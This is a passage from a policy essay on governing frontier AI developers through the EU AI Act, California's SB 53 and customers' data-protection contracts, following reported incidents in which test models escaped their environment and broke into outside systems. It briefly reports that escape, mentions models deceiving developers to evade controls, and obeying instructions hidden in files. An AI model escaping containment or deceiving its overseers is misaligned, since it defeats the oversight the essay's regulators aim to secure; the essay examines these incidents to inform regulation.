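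The official's argument makes practical sense, because the exemption exists to protect research and the harm happened outside the research. But it doesn't fit the wording of Article 2(8) easily. The exemption applies until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither of those in the ordinary sense. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system outside the laboratory to gather data, which OpenAI had not meant to do.

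The Commission has better arguments about the models already on sale. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, and Forlini reported on 29 July that it had come out that month. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market before the break-in, Article 2(8) would protect OpenAI much less for that model. It is harder for the Commission to reach the more capable prototype, which The Next Web describes as having done most of the work. Küsters's argument is therefore strong for the prototype but doesn't settle the whole case against OpenAI.

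The Act's duties also cover risks from a model's development. If OpenAI's risk assessment for a model on the market had ignored what the model might do in tests, the Commission could treat that omission as a failure even though the tests were exempt.

Pistillo also argues that the Act can cover a company's internal use of a model, as distinct from testing it, unless the sole purpose of that use is scientific research. On his reading, a provider could be putting a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU. This could bring a long period under the Act, since OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The argument would not easily cover the July break-in, which began in a test, because Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is probably exempt.

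### What authorities have done

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to Foo. The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission's first move under the new powers, which became public on 26 August, was to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

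Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests under the Act covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. A customer's data protection lawyer would have little reason to ask that about an unreleased model.

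The two companies cannot ignore the Commission's requests as easily as a customer's, because a false or incomplete answer to the Commission can itself lead to a fine. This may be the easiest part of the Commission's case to enforce, although a company could still argue that the Commission had no power to ask about exempt research.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

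American authorities have mostly used older laws. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both developers in October, and that a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems. HSF Kramer is less sure about responsibility under criminal law, because British hacking offences require a person with the necessary knowledge or intent.

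SB 53 was in force during the incident, but its reporting duty does not clearly apply. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and none is known. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking ability was designed to provoke an escape. California's attorney general might do better to compare OpenAI's published framework with what its staff did after the alert on 27 June. If they broke the framework, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for each violation.

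## Is it wise to rely on customers' data duties for AI safety?

A European data protection authority can fine a developer, even one that is only a processor, far more than California can fine it for breaking its own safety framework. This makes relying on customers' data duties attractive to anyone who wants safer models soon. But these duties probably work better as a supplement to frontier AI laws than as a replacement, because they give a customer such as a hospital good reasons to ask questions about a model but little power to change it.

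### Large fines and lost customers

The simplest argument for relying on customers' duties is that the GDPR, HIPAA and the other rules already exist and have regulators to enforce them. The best reply is in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, although they do not discuss data protection. They argue that the most worrying properties of a frontier model, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training. They say customers generally could not detect these properties or deal with the risk, and might themselves be the victims if a model blackmailed its users. Their argument is about all rules on the use of AI, but it applies with more force to data duties, which cover only part of what a customer does with a model.

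Some proposals would regulate the company rather than its models, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such rules could cover dangers that don't come from a model itself, such as theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee or the company quietly dropping a safety procedure. The German hospital's processing agreement would be relevant to the theft or sabotage only if the thief or saboteur could also access patients' data.

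Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies. Data duties have an advantage here because the GDPR binds suppliers of any size. But the advantage disappears if a smaller company publishes its model's weights, because it then receives no customers' data.

A second argument is that losing hospitals and banks would cost a developer more than most penalties. This is plausible at least for HIPAA, whose fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. But Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business. The developer would lose little if the firm behind the booking assistant left.

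Customers have more influence together, as Anthropic found when banks and other large buyers objected to its retention rule. But those buyers used their influence to limit how much possible misuse Anthropic could see. Buyers press for what they need, which for a hospital is mainly protection for its own patients.

### Who knows enough to judge the risk?

The hospital does know things that the developer does not. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of a model's general abilities often predict poorly how well it will do a particular job. They call rules for general-purpose systems "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain" for each use. For the booking assistant, that would include the firm's server, which can refuse to open another patient's record whatever the model requests.

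Cobbe and colleagues reply that a company cannot see past a certain point in its supply chain, which they call the accountability horizon. The hospital knows the software firm and perhaps the developer, but not how the developer trained the model, and the developer does not know how the hospital uses it. Often nobody knows enough about both the training and the use to assess the risk reliably.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, or may not know that it has created one. Some risks arise only when components are combined. For example, a model that follows instructions closely and a calendar tool that accepts any request might each pass their own tests, but together cancel a hospital ward's appointments.

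Reed and colleagues add that liability can discourage customers from monitoring their AI closely, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem, and those that monitor little can plead ignorance. Regulators can weaken this incentive, and the UK's data protection regulator promises to take self-reporting into account.

Customers' knowledge is most useful for hazards that arise in their own work, such as a mix-up between two patients at a hospital. It doesn't help them judge whether the same model could assist someone with a biological weapon, because a hospital's appointments provide no evidence about that.

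### Passing responsibility down the chain

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the GDPR's roles do not match who holds power. The customer is usually the controller and carries most of the responsibility, even if it is a small company with no AI expertise or access to the provider's systems. The provider is usually only a processor, even though it writes the contract and largely determines what the model does. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers typically claim to be processors even when they use customers' data for their own purposes, which probably makes them controllers.

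*Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards et al., 2024) describes a related pattern in the terms of generative AI services, which it examined in early 2023. It calls this a "platformisation paradigm", in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, without being subject to the rules that increasingly bind those companies. The study was a pilot, and providers have since rewritten their terms.

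A customer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its output.

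European courts and regulators look at the facts to decide who is a controller, so a contract cannot settle the question. This reply to Cobbe and colleagues is right in law, but somebody has to bring the case. The hospital is unlikely to, because if it won, it would have to justify disclosing patients' messages to a second controller.

Standard terms make it harder for customers to challenge providers. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 widely available tools, all of which had online terms. The overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms unilaterally at any time. A substantial majority disclaimed warranties, capped damages and required users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. Some terms were milder than expected. For example, 51 per cent required arbitration, against 66 per cent in an earlier study of online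 terms in other industries.

Newman and Sawicki studied American law and tools open to ordinary users, so their figures are weak evidence about a bank's negotiated contract. They are better evidence of what a small software firm accepts with a click. Large buyers can get better terms, as the European Commission and the Dutch public sector did with Microsoft. That answers the objection for organisations with similar bargaining power, but a small firm gains only if the supplier extends the improved terms to everyone.

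Contracts can bind foreign companies more easily than regulators can. A German hospital's terms can bind a Californian company without a treaty, whereas Reed and colleagues expect foreign governments to object when a regulator extends its rules to companies in their countries. But the hospital's contract covers only the hospital's data. It does not cover other work, such as cleaning and labelling training data, which Cobbe and colleagues describe providers moving to countries with cheaper labour and weaker privacy law.

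### Deletion and detection

Cobbe and colleagues want providers to know more about what happens further down the supply chain, partly by monitoring how customers use or misuse their services. Customers' data duties make this harder when they lead to zero data retention.

Systems that leave the logs with the customer, such as the one Anthropic released in November, are a partial answer. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest know-your-customer checks like those banks make, which avoid the conflict altogether because the developer can find out who a software firm is and what it plans to do without seeing any patient's messages. Such checks would not stop someone using an honest customer's stolen credentials, so they supplement monitoring but don't replace it.

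### Regulators' expertise

Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to work out the risks of autonomous AI from the reports they receive. A data protection authority would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a model adequately for hacking ability. Direct regulators have the same problem, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and money that effective oversight of agents requires. This shortage is an argument for putting the few available experts in one office, such as the EU's AI Office, because spreading them among dozens of data protection authorities would leave each with too few.

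Direct regulation is also limited. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. The first claim fits American law better than European law, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and lets the European Commission order them to do so. Weak American law is a good reason for customers to ask developers for more, but it does not turn a data security duty into a duty to build a safer model.

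### Safety clauses in contracts

Several proposals would use customers' contracts or regulators to impose duties on AI developers that go beyond protecting personal data. The simplest is to write safety terms into public procurement and supplier contracts.

British finance offers a precedent. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that the rule led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. It worked because many valuable customers had to ask for the same things.

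Hospitals and government departments could do the same if their regulators or central buyers gave them a common list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting model weights, so a contract clause requiring these would add little. A more useful clause would require the developer to tell customers when one of its models has broken into an outside system, even if no customer's data were involved, because ordinary breach clauses do not cover that case.

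Reed and colleagues expect providers to resist promises about how agents will behave, because nobody can predict the behaviour well enough. Promises to disclose incidents, share test results and admit an outside evaluator should be easier to obtain, since the developer controls whether it keeps them. The customer would also need a remedy it could realistically use. A right to leave would do little for the booking firm unless it has already tested its assistant on another model.

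Someone would also have to assess the disclosures. The German hospital could not tell whether a developer had properly fixed the fault behind a break-in, so its contract would have to let it pass the report to a body that can judge the fix.

### Designating AI developers as critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can already oversee designated technology suppliers directly, but neither regime covers a specialist AI developer yet. Reed and colleagues expect all the major specialist developers to become candidates for designation in the UK once financial firms depend on their models.

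Designation suits a hazard that no individual customer can see. If many banks run agents built on the same few models, the agents may adopt similar strategies without any agreement between the banks, and sell the same assets at the same time. Each bank's records would look normal. A regulator that oversaw both the banks and the developer could test for this. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

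Designation would need a different legal test to serve wider safety purposes. The British Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A supplier whose model helped someone attack a hospital would not normally meet that test. Parliament would have to extend the test or give the job to a regulator that covers more than finance.

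Regulators would also need to know who depends on which suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on relationships between companies in the AI industry as relatively underdeveloped. Financial firms' registers of suppliers help, but most hospitals and software firms have no duty to file one. If the booking firm switched developers, health regulators might not find out.

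Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to analyse the risks, since they employ most of the people who could. Microsoft funded their research, which is a reason for some caution. A stronger reason is that, according to ARI, developers have retreated from their own commitments. If developers did the analysis, outside experts would need enough access to the models to check it.

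If one country after another designates a developer, the developer could also face contradictory duties. Reed and colleagues think this is manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate globally, but much harder to manage in fields such as online content, where national rules differ sharply.

### Information duties under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act already requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build it into their own systems enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer may protect its trade secrets. The software firm is entitled to this documentation, but the German hospital is not, so it depends on what the firm passes on. If the firm switched to an open-weight model under an open-source licence, it might lose the entitlement, unless the model was powerful enough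 to count as a systemic risk.

Reed and colleagues consider these duties too generic. A developer must document known bias in its training data, but it does not have to work out how the model's risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably could not. The minimum list of information for customers also omits safety evaluation results, which the developer documents for the AI Office.

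To make the duties more useful, regulators could publish lists of what each kind of customer should ask for. Reed and colleagues note that such guidance would not oblige suppliers to answer but would make it harder for them to refuse. A list for hospitals might include how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a patient's file, and advance notice of changes to the model. Customers would also have to report problems to the developer, because if three hospitals saw the assistant confuse patients in the same way, only the developer could establish whether the model was at fault.

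Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even full disclosure leaves open who must act on it. The Act partly settles this for high-risk systems, such as some used in education or the courts. An organisation must suspend its use of such a system when it has reason to think the system may pose a risk. If hundreds of organisations received the same warning and had to stop at once, the developer would lose revenue until it fixed the model. A data security duty rarely puts that kind of pressure on a developer to change the model itself.

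The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and an assistant that only books appointments would probably fall outside them. The arrangement would also give a developer a reason to hide a flaw, because disclosing it would reduce its sales. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its information duties, but the arrangement would work only if developers expected the Commission to discover what they withheld.
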